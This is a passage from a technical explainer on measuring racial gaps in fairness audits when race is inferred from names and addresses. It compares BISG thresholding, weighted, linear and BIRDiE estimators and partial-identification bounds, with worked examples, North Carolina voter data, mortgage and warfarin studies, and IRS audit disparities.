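Here w₁ is the share of people assigned to group 1 who belong to group 0, and w₀ is the share of those assigned to group 0 who belong to group 1. If w₁ is 15% and w₀ is 25%, a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 6.

BISG uses both surname and address, so the net error can be positive or negative. In McCartan and colleagues' test on North Carolina voters, Black voters were 54.6 points more likely than white voters to be registered Democrats. Assigning each voter to the most likely race gave a gap of only 32.5 points, though this was closer to the true gap than the weighted estimate of 24.1 points.

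Fisher and colleagues found an error in the same direction in 54,248 mortgage applications from the Los Angeles area in 2023. The public records omit names, so the researchers gave each applicant a random surname drawn from those common in the applicant's racial group. In the real data, the Black approval rate was 86.9% of the white rate. A cut-off of 0.5, the most-likely-group rule and the weighted estimator all put the ratio closer to 100%, mainly by overestimating Black approval. This was partly because random surnames carry no information about approval beyond race, which is the condition under which surname-based estimates understate a gap. The standard probabilities also contributed, because they reflected the population of Los Angeles, which is 45% Hispanic, but only 17% of the applicants were Hispanic.

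### Regressions on assigned race

Auditors often want to compare groups while holding other factors, such as age, fixed. They usually do this with a regression that includes an indicator for each race. A draft rule for life insurers in Colorado proposed running such a regression on race assigned by BIFSG. Xin and colleagues studied how using assigned race affects the results.

They used the 1.85 million North Carolina voters on whom they had checked BIFSG's accuracy. All were licensed drivers in the 100 ZIP codes with the most voters. They assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age group and gender, taken from a price-comparison website. The premiums are all for a hypothetical customer with a clean record, good credit and a 2017 Honda Accord, so racial differences in them can come only from where people live, their age and their gender.

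With no other variables, a regression on race indicators simply compares group averages. If the auditor uses assigned race, the average for assigned group j covers everyone with that label, whatever their true group. Write nₖⱼ for the number of people from true group k whom the auditor assigned to j, and βₖ for the true average in group k. If people with the wrong label are otherwise typical of their true group, the expected average for assigned group j is

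Σₖ nₖⱼ · βₖ ÷ Σₖ nₖⱼ

This is an average of several groups' averages, weighted by the number of people from each group. The study's counts illustrate this for the gap between Black and white drivers.

| True group | Average premium above white drivers' | Share of those assigned Black | Share of those assigned white |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | $0 | 21.6% | 86.1% |
| Black | $2.66 | 73.9% | 10.7% |
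| Hispanic | $3.55 | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Asian | $2.04 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Other | $2.53 | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Average of the mixture | | $2.08 | $0.37 |

Mixing should therefore reduce the Black–white gap from $2.66 a month to $1.71, because including white drivers labeled Black lowers the "Black" average and including Black drivers labeled white raises the "white" average. But the regression on assigned race gave a quite different result.

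| Gap with white drivers | Reported race | Expected from mixing alone | Assigned race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Other | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |

The estimate for Black drivers is twice as large as mixing the groups would produce, and with 1.85 million drivers, random mislabelling cannot explain the difference. The people with wrong labels must differ from the rest of their group. BIFSG uses the ZIP code, so it tends to label Black drivers in mostly white areas as white and white drivers in mostly Black areas as Black. If premiums are higher in mostly Black areas, this exaggerates the gap, as the tracts did in the mortgage data.

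Xin and colleagues' second experiment supports this explanation. For every 100 Black drivers a ZIP code had beyond the number implied by the statewide share, BIFSG's count of Black drivers minus the true count rose by about 22. (The paper defines this error as true minus assigned, but its reported averages fit only the reverse.) The part of the labelling error that racial make-up did not predict was also correlated with premiums, even after the researchers accounted for local income, poverty and unemployment.

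Using assigned race still exaggerated the Black–white gap after controlling for other factors. With age and gender in the regression, the gap was $2.55 using reported race and $3.26 using assigned race. Adding the three economic measures reduced these gaps to $1.74 and $2.27. With all these controls, the results for the other groups differed by less than 6 cents between reported and assigned race.

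The paper mainly warns that using assigned race shrinks disparities towards the majority group. That is true of the mixing formula, but in the regressions with controls, the only large distortion exaggerates a gap. The paper also proves that mixing must reduce the overall spread between groups if, for every pair of groups, equal numbers of people are mislabelled in each direction. Xin and colleagues call the mislabelling between Black and white voters comparatively balanced, yet BIFSG labelled 140,072 Black voters as white and only 82,036 white voters as Black.

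The size of the exaggeration may not carry over to real customers. In this dataset, location helps determine both the label and the premium, and individual driving records and credit histories play no part. Where premiums also depend on those records and histories, location would explain less of the variation in premiums.

### When the probabilities are nearly certain

Fisher and colleagues point out that thresholding gives the same result as the weighted estimator and the standard formula when every probability is 0 or 1. The threshold and weighted estimates differ only slightly when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. If the districts in the running example were 98% and 2% group 1 instead of 80% and 20%, the threshold estimate of the gap would still be 10 points and the weighted estimate would be 9.6.

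An auditor can check how close to certain the probabilities are by estimating w and m. If the probabilities are calibrated among the people being counted, both can be estimated from p. The average of 1 − p among those assigned to group 1 estimates w, the share of them who are not in group 1. The sum of p over everyone not assigned to group 1, divided by the sum of p over everyone, estimates m, the share of group 1's members who were not assigned to it. If both are 2% and no two rates in the error formula differ by more than 20 points, the estimate for group 1 is off by at most 0.02 × 20 + 0.02 × 20 = 0.8 points.

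A high cut-off makes w small but may make m large, so the estimated error rate can still be wrong. Suppose group 1 has 1,000 members who repaid their loans. 300 of them live in areas where they pass a cut-off of 0.9, and the model wrongly flags 20% of them. The other 700 live in mixed areas, where it wrongly flags 10%. The true rate is 13%, but an auditor who counts only people who pass the cut-off reports about 20%, even though nearly every label is correct.

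US racial data rarely meet the stricter test. Dasanaike and Imai found that standard BISG's errors for voters with unlisted surnames varied markedly with neighbourhood income, so the people who pass a cut-off may be richer or poorer than the rest of their group. American Indian and Alaska Native people are hard to identify from names and addresses, so a high cut-off may leave too few of them to calculate a rate. When the probabilities are close enough to 0 or 1 for thresholding to be safe, the weighted estimator gives nearly the same answer without a cut-off.

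## What data without group labels can determine

In the running example, the weighted estimator gives a gap of 6 points and the threshold estimator gives 10. Both use the same data, but the results differ because the two methods fill in the missing group labels differently. An auditor can instead leave the labels blank and work out which gaps are possible given the data.

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind would determine its value. If several values would still fit the data, the quantity is unidentifiable, and those values make up its partial identification set. Kallus and colleagues proved that gaps between groups are generally unidentifiable from proxies alone, and worked out which values remain possible.

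### Two datasets that share only the proxies

Kallus and colleagues treat an audit as combining two datasets. The lender's records contain each person's proxy variables, prediction and true outcome, but not their group. A census or similar source contains proxy variables and groups, but no predictions or outcomes. In their example, the lender approved a borrower named Jones in ZIP code 94122, who then defaulted. In the other dataset, people with that surname and ZIP code are 47% white and 31% Asian or Pacific Islander. Nothing in either dataset links the default to a race. With more data, the auditor would know the default rate and racial make-up of the Joneses in 94122 more precisely, but still not the race of those who defaulted.

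The analysis assumes that both datasets describe the same population, though it is enough that each group's share at each proxy value is the same in both. This is the calibration condition, so a range computed from badly calibrated probabilities may not contain the true value.

### The limits on each cell

In North, 50 of the 1,000 people with a negative outcome have a wrong flag, and 200 of the 1,000 belong to group 1. Let x be the number who fit both descriptions.

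| North | Group 1 | Group 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged | x | 50 − x | 50 |
| Correctly not flagged | 200 − x | 750 + x | 950 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The auditor knows every total, so x determines all four cells. No cell can be negative, so x can be anything from 0 to 50. For South, with 150 wrong flags and 800 members of group 1, the same reasoning gives a range of 0 to 150.

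Group 1 could therefore account for none of the town's 200 false positives or for all of them. If it accounts for none, its false positive rate is 0% and group 0's is 20%. If it accounts for all of them, the rates are reversed. The gap is between −20 and +20 points, and each additional false positive in group 1 raises it by 0.2 points. The weighted estimate corresponds to 130 false positives in group 1, and the other two cases in the table of three possible truths correspond to 154 and 102.

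For any proxy value, let f be the share of people with a wrong flag and p the share in group 1. Then

max(0, f + p − 1) ≤ P(A = 1, F = 1 | Z) ≤ min(f, p)

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits. The upper limit holds because the people who are both wrongly flagged and in group 1 cannot outnumber the people who are wrongly flagged or the people in group 1. The lower limit holds because two categories whose shares add up to more than 1 must overlap by at least the excess. Averaging the limits over everyone counted and dividing by the group's share gives the lowest and highest possible error rates for group 1. Group 1's lowest rate occurs with group 0's highest, because a wrongly flagged person who is not in one group is in the other. The gap can therefore take any value in its range, including both ends.

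The distance between the two limits is always the smallest of f, 1 − f, p and 1 − p, so

width of the range = E[min(f, 1 − f, p, 1 − p)] ÷ [P(A = 1) · P(A = 0)]

In the running example, the smallest number is 0.05 in North and 0.15 in South, which average 0.1. Dividing that average by 0.25 gives 0.4, or 40 percentage points.

The next table keeps the same wrong flags but makes the districts more segregated.

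| Group 1's share in North / South | False positives that could be in group 1 | Possible gap, in points | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 80% | 0 to 200 | −20 to +20 | +6 |
| 10% / 90% | 50 to 200 | −10 to +20 | +8 |
| 5% / 95% | 100 to 200 | 0 to +20 | +9 |
| 2% / 98% | 130 to 170 | +6 to +14 | +9.6 |
| 0% / 100% | 150 | +10 | +10 |

In the first row, knowing the districts does not narrow the range. An auditor who knew only that 200 of the 2,000 people were wrongly flagged and that half of the 2,000 belonged to group 1 would get the same range, −20 to +20. When errors are rare, f is usually the smallest of the four numbers, and the proxies narrow the range only where p or 1 − p is smaller than f. If the false positive rate is 10% everywhere, these are the places where group 1 makes up less than 10% or more than 90% of the people counted.

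Rare errors also keep the range of possible gaps narrow when the groups are large. If the model wrongly flagged only 1% of people in each district, the gap could not exceed 2 points in either direction. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) derives a related limit on a model's average error and calibration error. Both must be small for every group if the model is accurate enough, even if the proxies are weak. A small group's false positive rate is not limited in this way. If a group has 20 members among 2,000 people and the model wrongly flags 20 people, the group's rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

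### When only one value remains

By the width formula, the range shrinks to a single value only if either p or f is 0 or 1 at every proxy value. If p is 0 or 1, the proxies reveal the person's group. If f is 0 or 1, they reveal whether the person has a wrong flag, so it doesn't matter which neighbour belongs to which group. The variable that is 0 or 1 can be p in one district and f in another.

Kallus and colleagues state that measures involving both the prediction and the true outcome are identifiable only if each proxy value determines either the group or the combination of prediction and outcome. For selection rates, each value need only determine the group or the prediction. They also prove that the selection gap is unidentifiable whenever any share of people, however small, have proxy values that leave both group and prediction uncertain, as a surname and address nearly always do.

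An auditor can also get a single value by assuming that, among people with the same proxy values, group membership is independent of prediction and outcome. In the running example, this gives the weighted estimate of 6 points. Kallus and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic, since a few proxies are unlikely to capture everything that connects race with loan decisions. It also rules out different treatment of people with the same name and address, which an auditor may be looking for. *Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration* (2026) makes a similar point about regressions. If group membership is independent of the outcome given the probability and the other variables, the effect of group membership in the regression must be zero.

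Neither dataset can be used to test the assumption, because the test would require groups and errors for the same people.

### Unknown denominators

Calculating the range of −20 to +20 requires knowing how many people with negative outcomes belong to each group. Census tables describe all residents, so they supply the denominators for selection rates but not for false positive or true positive rates.

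Suppose each district also has 1,000 people with a positive outcome, and that group 1 now makes up 20% of all 2,000 residents in North and 80% of all 2,000 in South. Group 1's false positive rate is highest if the group includes as many false positives and as few true negatives as possible.

| | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of group 1 | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Most who could be wrongly flagged | 50 | 150 | 200 |
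| Fewest who could be correctly not flagged | 0 | 450 | 450 |

In South, 850 people are correctly unflagged and group 0 has only 400 members, so at least 450 of those 850 must belong to group 1. Group 1's rate could then be as high as 200 ÷ 650, or 30.8%, while group 0's is zero. At the opposite extreme, group 0's rate is 26.7% and group 1's is zero. The gap could therefore be anywhere from −26.7 to +30.8 points, a wider range than before, although the model has made no more mistakes.

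An auditor can sometimes determine the direction of the gap even when the denominator is unknown. The crude lending model described earlier flags everyone in South and nobody in North. Its true false positive gap is +50 points, but from the district alone an auditor can tell only that the gap lies between +33 and +100. That range is wide, but it is entirely positive, so the auditor can rule out that the model favours group 1.

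With three or more groups, an auditor may want to know which combinations of gaps are possible. Suppose group 0 in the running example again consists of groups 2 and 3, with 300 and 700 negatives. Group 2 could have as many as 150 of the 200 false positives, so the lowest possible gap between groups 1 and 2 is −50 points. Group 3 could also have as many as 150, so the lowest possible gap between groups 1 and 3 is −21.4 points. Both cannot happen at once, because together they would require 300 false positives. If a report listed the two ranges separately, readers could infer that combinations inconsistent with the data are possible.

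For selection rates, the set of possible combinations is convex, meaning that any mixture of two possible combinations is also possible. Kallus and colleagues can therefore trace its outline with linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints. For true positive rates, the set is generally not convex because each rate is a ratio of two unknowns. The researchers try many possible values for the denominators, solve a linear program for each, and report the smallest convex set that contains the results. That set may include impossible combinations.

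Fan, Pass and Shi (2025), in *Partial Identification in Moment Models with Incomplete Data via Optimal Transport*, found a way to compute the exact set. They start with two shares of the whole population for each group, which are the members with a positive outcome and a positive prediction, and the members with a positive outcome and a negative prediction. The possible values of these shares form a convex set, and dividing the first share by the sum of the two gives the group's true positive rate. The paper also gives formulas for the smallest and largest possible values of any single gap, however many groups there are, and an algorithm for several gaps at once that is much faster than the earlier search.

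### Mortgages and warfarin

Kallus and colleagues applied their method to mortgage approvals and to an algorithm for dosing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. In both cases they knew everyone's race, so they could check the ranges against the true gaps.

The mortgage data covered white, Black, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants in 2011 and 2012 with incomes up to $100,000. The researchers used a random sample of 14,903 applications as the lender's records and estimated race probabilities from the full data. The proxies were the applicant's county, income, or both. The data do not show who defaulted, so the researchers could compare only approval rates.

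Every range contained the true gap, but all of them were wide and included zero. A larger sample would have narrowed them only a little, because random error added only slightly to their width. County predicted race better than income did, and using both was barely better than using county alone. None of the proxies predicted very well who got a loan.

The width formula shows why such proxies fail. Suppose that in every county, a group makes up 10% of applicants and lenders approve 75% of all applicants. The approved applicants could include every member of the group or none of them, so the group's approval rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

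For income, the researchers also assumed that the racial make-up of approved applicants, and of rejected ones, changes gradually as income rises. They used the strongest version of this assumption consistent with the data. The results suggested that lenders approved white applicants at a higher rate than Black applicants or at about the same rate. They did not show how large that gap was, or whether white or Asian applicants had the higher approval rate.

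The range should be narrower with BISG, though these results do not show by how much. Mortgage records omit surnames, and a county is much larger and more mixed than a census tract, so using surnames and tracts would bring more probabilities close to 0 or 1.

The warfarin data covered 4,891 white, Black and Asian patients whose doctors had found the right dose by adjusting it over several weeks. The researchers fitted a regression to predict each patient's dose and counted any dose above 35 mg a week as high. The true positive rate is the share of patients needing a high dose for whom the regression recommended one. The researchers used half of the patients for the audit and the other half to estimate race probabilities. The proxies for race were variants of two genes (CYP2C9 and VKORC1), the patient's other medications, or both.

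| Proxies | What the range showed about true positive rates |
|---|---|
| Genes | Lower for Asian patients than for the rest; direction unclear for Black and white patients |
| Medications | Direction unclear for Black and white patients |
| Both | Lower for Asian patients than for the rest; higher for Black patients than for the rest |

With both proxies, the range also showed a substantial gap between white and Asian patients. The direction of the gap between white and Black patients remained unclear throughout. This is consistent with the table's result for Black patients, which compares them with white and Asian patients combined.

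The genetic variants narrow the range in two ways. They are strongly associated with race, which moves p towards 0 or 1. They also help determine the dose a patient needs, and the algorithm uses them as inputs, so they predict both the outcome and the recommendation. In the mortgage data, location and income predicted neither race nor loan decisions well enough to do the same. But a lender could not easily copy the warfarin study, which had patients' race and genes in the same dataset. Few public tables break down race by anything that closely predicts loan decisions.

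### Where newer limits come from

For two groups, the limits are the tightest that can be calculated from the data, so narrowing them requires additional information.

Incomplete records can narrow the range of possible values. *Sharp Fréchet–Hoeffding Bounds under Selectively Incomplete Observation* (Tabri, 2026) studies cases where the overall distribution of each variable is known and some people's records are partly filled in. The method makes no assumption about why the other entries are missing. In an example about incomes across three generations, it lowers the maximum possible share of families in the bottom fifth in all three generations from 20% to 11.25%, even though no record contains more than one generation's income.

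Tabri's reasoning also applies to fairness audits, although Tabri does not discuss them. Suppose 40 of the 200 wrongly flagged people in the running example have truthfully stated their group, 30 of them in group 1 and 10 in group 0. Group 1 must then have between 30 and 190 of the false positives, so the gap lies between −14 and +18 points. These bounds hold even if the people who stated their group are quite unlike those who did not.

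*Identification of Latent Group Effects under Conditional Calibration*, another recent paper, covers the case where the membership probabilities are wrong. Given a maximum size for the calibration error, which the auditor has to choose, it derives the tightest limit on the resulting error in a regression estimate of a group's effect.

### Are such wide ranges any use?

Kallus and colleagues argue that a large set of possible values is itself a finding, because it shows that the data cannot support a conclusion. In the running example, a range from −20 to +20 may give a lender or regulator no basis for action, but it shows that the sign of any single estimate comes from the auditor's assumptions. Kallus and colleagues also point out that a wide range is informative if it lies well away from zero.

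Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) give an example of such a range in *Beyond Internal Data*. They trained a model on census income records without using anyone's sex, then split the data so that no table contained both sex and all the model's inputs. In every joint distribution that fitted the tables, the ratio of the two sexes' selection rates was below 0.8, the threshold US employment regulators use to flag possible discrimination. An auditor could therefore have reported that the ratio was below the threshold without knowing its exact value.

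In their 25,000 simulated audits with three yes-or-no variables, the range for the selection-rate gap always contained the true gap but was 57 points wide on average. Ramineni and colleagues note that many of the possibilities in a range may be unrealistic. At the −20 end of the range in the running example, for instance, the model would wrongly flag 75% of group 0's members in South and none of group 1's members there. An auditor may reasonably doubt this but needs outside knowledge to rule it out.

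The objection is stronger when the range can be used as an excuse, since a lender whose model really has a gap of 10.8 points could cite −20 to +20 as a reason to do nothing. Researchers also still report estimates from proxies and list the problem as a caveat. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), an audit of car insurance quotes that infers minority areas from census data, cites the result of Kallus and colleagues among its limitations. It adds that these limitations do not affect the validity of its statistical corrections. That may be true, but correcting for chance does not establish which group the person receiving each quote belongs to.

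The middle of the range can be far from the true gap. In the running example, giving every possible number of false positives in group 1 equal weight produces an average gap of zero, even when the true gap is 10.8 points. Ramineni and colleagues recommend reporting a similar figure, the average over all the possibilities they generate, because in their simulations it differed from the true selection-rate gap by only 0.2 points on average. But that average difference was small because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, and the standard deviation of the difference was 15 points.

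## Narrowing the range with labelled records or assumptions

In the running example, any gap between −20 and +20 points fits the data. To narrow that range, an auditor needs either true group labels for some of the people or an assumption about how names, places and mistakes are related. One method needs only a few labels because it combines the weighted estimate with a second estimate that tends to err in the opposite direction.

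### The linear estimator

For the false positive rate, the auditor takes everyone whose true outcome is negative and fits a regression line that predicts wrong flags from p. The slope is the linear estimate of the gap. It is the change in the predicted error rate as p goes from 0 (certainly in group 0) to 1 (certainly in group 1).

In the running example, the line passes through 5% at p = 0.2 and 15% at p = 0.8, so its slope is 10 points ÷ 0.6, or 16.7 points. Extending the line to p = 0 and p = 1 gives estimated false positive rates of 1.7% for group 0 and 18.3% for group 1, although nobody in the town has either probability.

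The weighted estimate from the same data is 6 points. The two formulas differ only in the denominator. With F equal to 1 for a wrong flag and 0 otherwise, and p̄ for the average probability,

weighted gap = Cov(p, F) ÷ [p̄ · (1 − p̄)]

linear gap = Cov(p, F) ÷ Var(p)

Here the covariance is 0.015. Dividing it by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 gives 6 points, and dividing it by the variance of p, 0.09, gives 16.7. Elzayn and colleagues prove the general relationship:

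weighted gap = linear gap × Var(p) ÷ [p̄ · (1 − p̄)]

If the probabilities are calibrated, p̄ · (1 − p̄) is the variance of true membership, so the last factor is the share of that variance that the proxies explain. The two estimates therefore have the same sign, and the linear one is further from zero unless both are zero or every probability is 0 or 1. In the example, the share is 0.09 ÷ 0.25 = 0.36, and 0.36 × 16.7 = 6.

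The linear estimate is exactly right if, within each group, the error rate is the same at every p. In these data, that would require the model to wrongly flag 18.3% of group 1 and 1.7% of group 0 in both districts. The weighted estimate is right if the error rate depends on the district but not on the group.

### When the two estimates bracket the truth

Elzayn and colleagues also derive how far each estimate is from the true gap when the probabilities are calibrated among the people counted:

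weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(F, A | p)] ÷ Var(A)

linear gap = true gap + E[Cov(F, p | A)] ÷ Var(p)

Cov(F, A | p), the covariance in the earlier formula for the weighted estimator's error, is positive if group 1 has the higher error rate among people with the same p. Cov(F, p | A) is positive if the error rate rises with p among members of the same group. If both are positive on average, the true gap lies between the weighted and linear estimates.

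| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Cov(F, A \| p) | 0 | +0.012 | −0.014 |
| Average Cov(F, p \| A) | +0.0096 | +0.0053 | +0.0146 |
| Weighted estimate | 6 points | 6 points | 6 points |
| True gap | 6 points | 10.8 points | 0.4 points |
| Linear estimate | 16.7 points | 16.7 points | 16.7 points |

In case 2, group 1 has the higher error rate in each district, and both groups have higher error rates in South than in North. Both covariances are positive, and the true gap of 10.8 points lies between 6 and 16.7. In case 3, group 1 has a lower error rate than its neighbours, so the true gap is below both estimates, and an auditor who reported "6 to 16.7 points" without checking would be wrong.

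Even one sign is informative. When the two estimates are positive, the possibilities are as follows.

| Among people with the same p, group 1's error rate is | Within each group, as p rises, the error rate | The true gap is |
|---|---|---|
| higher | rises | between the two estimates |
| lower | rises | below the weighted estimate |
| higher | falls | above the linear estimate |

The two covariances cannot both be negative here, because the true gap would then have to be both below 6 and above 16.7. If both estimates are negative and both covariances are negative, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

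The auditor cannot find the sign of either covariance from the probabilities alone, because both involve A. The auditor also needs a labelled subsample, a set of people whose true group is known. One way to check the signs is to sort these people into bands of similar p, compare the groups' error rates within each band, and then compare the bands' error rates within each group.

### The test on voter files

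Elzayn and colleagues tested the method in Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Louisiana, North Carolina and South Carolina, where voters report their race when they register. In each state they trained a model to predict who voted in the 2016 election from seven facts, including age, gender and household income. They then compared its performance for Black and non-Black voters on a random sample of 150,000 people, using true race for only 1,500. For everyone they calculated race probabilities from names and addresses, which had an AUC between 0.85 and 0.90.

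The researchers estimated gaps in selection rate, false positive rate and true positive rate. A false positive here is someone the model predicted would vote but who did not. They checked the two covariances on the labelled voters, calculated the weighted and linear estimates on the whole sample, and widened the resulting interval to allow for sampling error.

All the intervals contained the true gap. They were on average 3.8 times narrower than those from the method of Kallus and colleagues, and up to 5.5 times narrower. They also nearly always showed which group had the higher rate. The Kallus intervals contained the true gap too, but consistently ran from −50 to +50 points.

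Kallus and colleagues' method uses no labels for the people in the audit, so the narrower intervals come from extra information as well as a different calculation. In a second test, on 1,226 people from the COMPAS dataset of criminal defendants, the intervals were only 1.7 times narrower on average, even though half the people had labels.

### Racial gaps in tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race and selects returns for audit without it. A related team, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025), used the method in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* to estimate that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

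The 2024 manuscript by Elzayn, Smith and colleagues covers about 148 million returns for 2014, of which the IRS audited 0.54%. The audit rate for Black taxpayers was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points higher than for everyone else. The lower figure is the weighted estimate and the higher one is the linear estimate. Their ratio implies that names and addresses explained about 60% of the variance in who is Black. The method of Kallus and colleagues gave limits too wide to show which group the IRS audited more.

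To check the covariances, the researchers matched taxpayers to North Carolina's voter records, which gave them the reported race of about 2.5 million people. Both covariances were positive. Black taxpayers had higher audit rates than other taxpayers with similar probabilities of being Black, and within each group the audit rate rose with that probability.

The researchers had expected both results. Black households have lower marriage rates than others, and unmarried parents may face more audits because of the rules on who can claim a child. Names and addresses capture the difference in marriage rates only partly, so a gap remains among people with the same p. Some evidence also suggests that Black Americans with more distinctively Black names have lower incomes on average, and people with lower incomes face more audits over part of the income range. That would make audits rise with p among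 Black taxpayers.

An audit rate is a selection rate, so a gap in audit rates between groups could reflect a gap in how much tax they underreport. To examine this among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers, the researchers used audits of randomly selected returns to divide claimants into ten bands by the amount of tax they had underreported. They estimated that Black claimants were audited more often in every band. They attributed much of the gap to a policy of prioritising overclaimed credits over other kinds of underreporting, such as hidden business income.

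The labels came from registered voters in North Carolina, and only 47% of the records had a unique match. The researchers reweighted the matched taxpayers to resemble the national population in age and other observed characteristics, but reweighting cannot guarantee that the state's audit gap equals the country's. The bracketing method requires only that each of the two covariances has the same sign in North Carolina as nationally.

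### When the labels would be enough on their own

An auditor who has a random labelled subsample can ignore the probabilities and compare the labelled members of each group directly. With enough labels, this works better than bracketing, because more labels make the direct estimate more precise but don't narrow the gap between the weighted and linear estimates.

Take case 2, with equal numbers of labelled people from each group, all with a negative outcome.

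| Labelled people | Direct estimate, with 95% margin of error | Bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10.8 ± 8.2 points | 6 to 16.7 points |
| 470 | 10.8 ± 5.3 points | 6 to 16.7 points |
| 1,000 | 10.8 ± 3.7 points | 6 to 16.7 points |

With more than about 470 labels, the direct estimate is more precise than the bracket. With 200, the bracket is narrower, but the auditor could not be sure that it applies, because the sign of the difference between neighbours in case 2 would remain in doubt. That difference averages 7.5 points, and its margin of error with 200 labels would be nearly 10 points either way. In this example, bracketing therefore helps only within a fairly small range of sample sizes.

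The labels alone might also have given a narrower interval in the voter-file test. An interval 3.8 times narrower than −50 to +50 is about 26 points wide. If a quarter of the 1,500 labelled voters were Black, comparing selection rates directly would have given a margin of at most 6 points either way, for a width of 12. Elzayn and colleagues simulated when labels alone are enough to train a fair model, a harder task that takes far more labels than measuring one gap. In their most complex simulation, 10,000 labels were too few to meet the fairness target.

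Bracketing has a clearer advantage when the labelled people are not a random sample. Suppose 10% of people in case 2 state their group, but only 5% of wrongly flagged members of group 1 do. In the labelled data, the false positive rates are then 8.3% for group 1 and 4.6% for group 0, a gap of 3.7 points, which is about a third of the true gap. Group 1 still has the higher rate within each district (4.7% against 4% in North, and 9.3% against 7% in South). The auditor therefore gets the sign of the gap right in both districts, and the bracket of 6 to 16.7 points still contains the true gap.

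Both methods fail if the pattern of non-response is stronger. If wrongly flagged members of group 1 answer at a quarter of the usual rate, group 1's apparent false positive rates fall to 2.4% in North and 4.9% in South, below group 0's. The auditor would then conclude that the true gap is less than 6 points.

*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) removes race and sex labels from a complete dataset, at random in some runs and selectively in others, and compares the results with an audit that has every label. It also compares pairs of fully labelled runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices, to show how much an audit's results vary even when no labels are missing.

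An auditor can also use labels to correct the probabilities. Elzayn and colleagues suggest regressing true membership on p among the labelled people, then replacing everyone's p with the regression's prediction. This makes the average probability correct for people like those with labels, but it can make the probabilities worse if the labelled people differ from everyone else. Measures such as positive predictive value count only flagged people, and each version of the model flags different people, so for these measures the auditor also has to repeat the check for each new version.

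### BIRDiE and the use of surnames

McCartan and colleagues' method, BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation), avoids the need for labels by assuming that a person's surname gives no further information about the outcome once their race, location and other recorded characteristics are known. Unlike the weighted estimator, BIRDiE allows race to affect the outcome among people with the same surname and location.

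To see how this helps, suppose the people in the running example have only two surnames, Ash and Birch. In both districts, 40% of group 1 and 90% of group 0 are called Ash. With the error rates from case 2, the auditor would see this:

| | People | p | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North, Ash | 800 | 0.10 | 36 | 4.5% |
| North, Birch | 200 | 0.60 | 14 | 7.0% |
| South, Ash | 500 | 0.64 | 67 | 13.4% |
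| South, Birch | 500 | 0.96 | 83 | 16.6% |

In North, the two surnames differ by 0.5 in p and by 2.5 points in the error rate. If surnames are related to the error rate only through group membership, a difference of 1 in p must correspond to 5 points, so group 0's rate in North is 4% and group 1's is 9%. The same calculation for South gives 7% and 17%. These are the true rates in case 2. Averaging each group's rates over the districts where its members live gives 4.6% for group 0 and 15.4% for group 1, a gap of 10.8 points.

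Adding surnames to the weighted estimator raises its estimate from 6 points to only 6.9. A single regression line through all four rows gives 14.1 because it counts the difference between districts as a difference between groups. Fitting a separate line for each district avoids this error.

Real data contain thousands of surnames, which give far more equations than unknowns. But many areas contain only a few people with each surname, and a line fitted to so few people can produce impossible rates, such as rates below zero. BIRDiE therefore uses a statistical model that keeps every rate between 0 and 100%. The version that McCartan and colleagues recommend also uses data from other areas to help estimate rates in areas with little data.

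To fit the model to a large dataset, a computer starts with the BISG probabilities and estimates each group's rates. It then uses those rates to update the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Take a person called Ash in North whom the model wrongly flagged. The initial probability of being in group 1 is 0.1. Since wrong flags are more common in group 1 there (9% against 4%), the updated probability is

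0.1 × 0.09 ÷ (0.1 × 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.04) = 0.2

Weighting by the updated probabilities gives exactly the BIRDiE estimate. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also proposed including the outcome among the proxies, but they needed records with true race to do it. BIRDiE uses the assumption about surnames instead.

### How well BIRDiE worked in North Carolina

In the North Carolina study described earlier, McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on the gap in Democratic registration between Black and white voters. They used a random sample of one million voters whose race was on file.

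| Method | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| True gap | 54.6 points |
| Weighted estimator | 24.1 points |
| Most likely race | 32.5 points |
| BIRDiE, each area separately | 47.9 points |
| BIRDiE, areas sharing information | 48.5 points |

The best BIRDiE estimate removed 80% of the weighted estimator's error, though it was still 6 points too low. Using more precise locations, such as census blocks instead of counties, made only a small difference to any of the methods.

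This test involved an outcome, party registration, but no classifier, so it does not show how well BIRDiE would estimate a gap in false positive rates, which depend on both the true outcome and the prediction. McCartan and colleagues describe two ways to handle a second variable. The auditor can combine the outcome and prediction into one variable with four values, estimate how common each value is in each group, and divide to get the false positive rates. Or the auditor can run BIRDiE on the true outcome first, then use the updated probabilities in a second run on the prediction. Both methods assume that surname gives no further information about the outcome or the prediction.

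In the test closest to estimating an error rate, McCartan and colleagues estimated party registration separately for people who did and did not vote in 2020. They measured accuracy by total variation distance, the largest error in any probability that could be calculated from the estimates. The distance was about 0.05 for both versions of BIRDiE, 0.15 for assigning each person the most likely race and 0.20 for weighting.

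### When surnames carry other information

The assumption fails if someone acts on the name itself. A landlord who rejects applicants with certain surnames, or a political campaign that chooses whom to contact by surname, creates a link between name and outcome that does not depend on the person's actual race.

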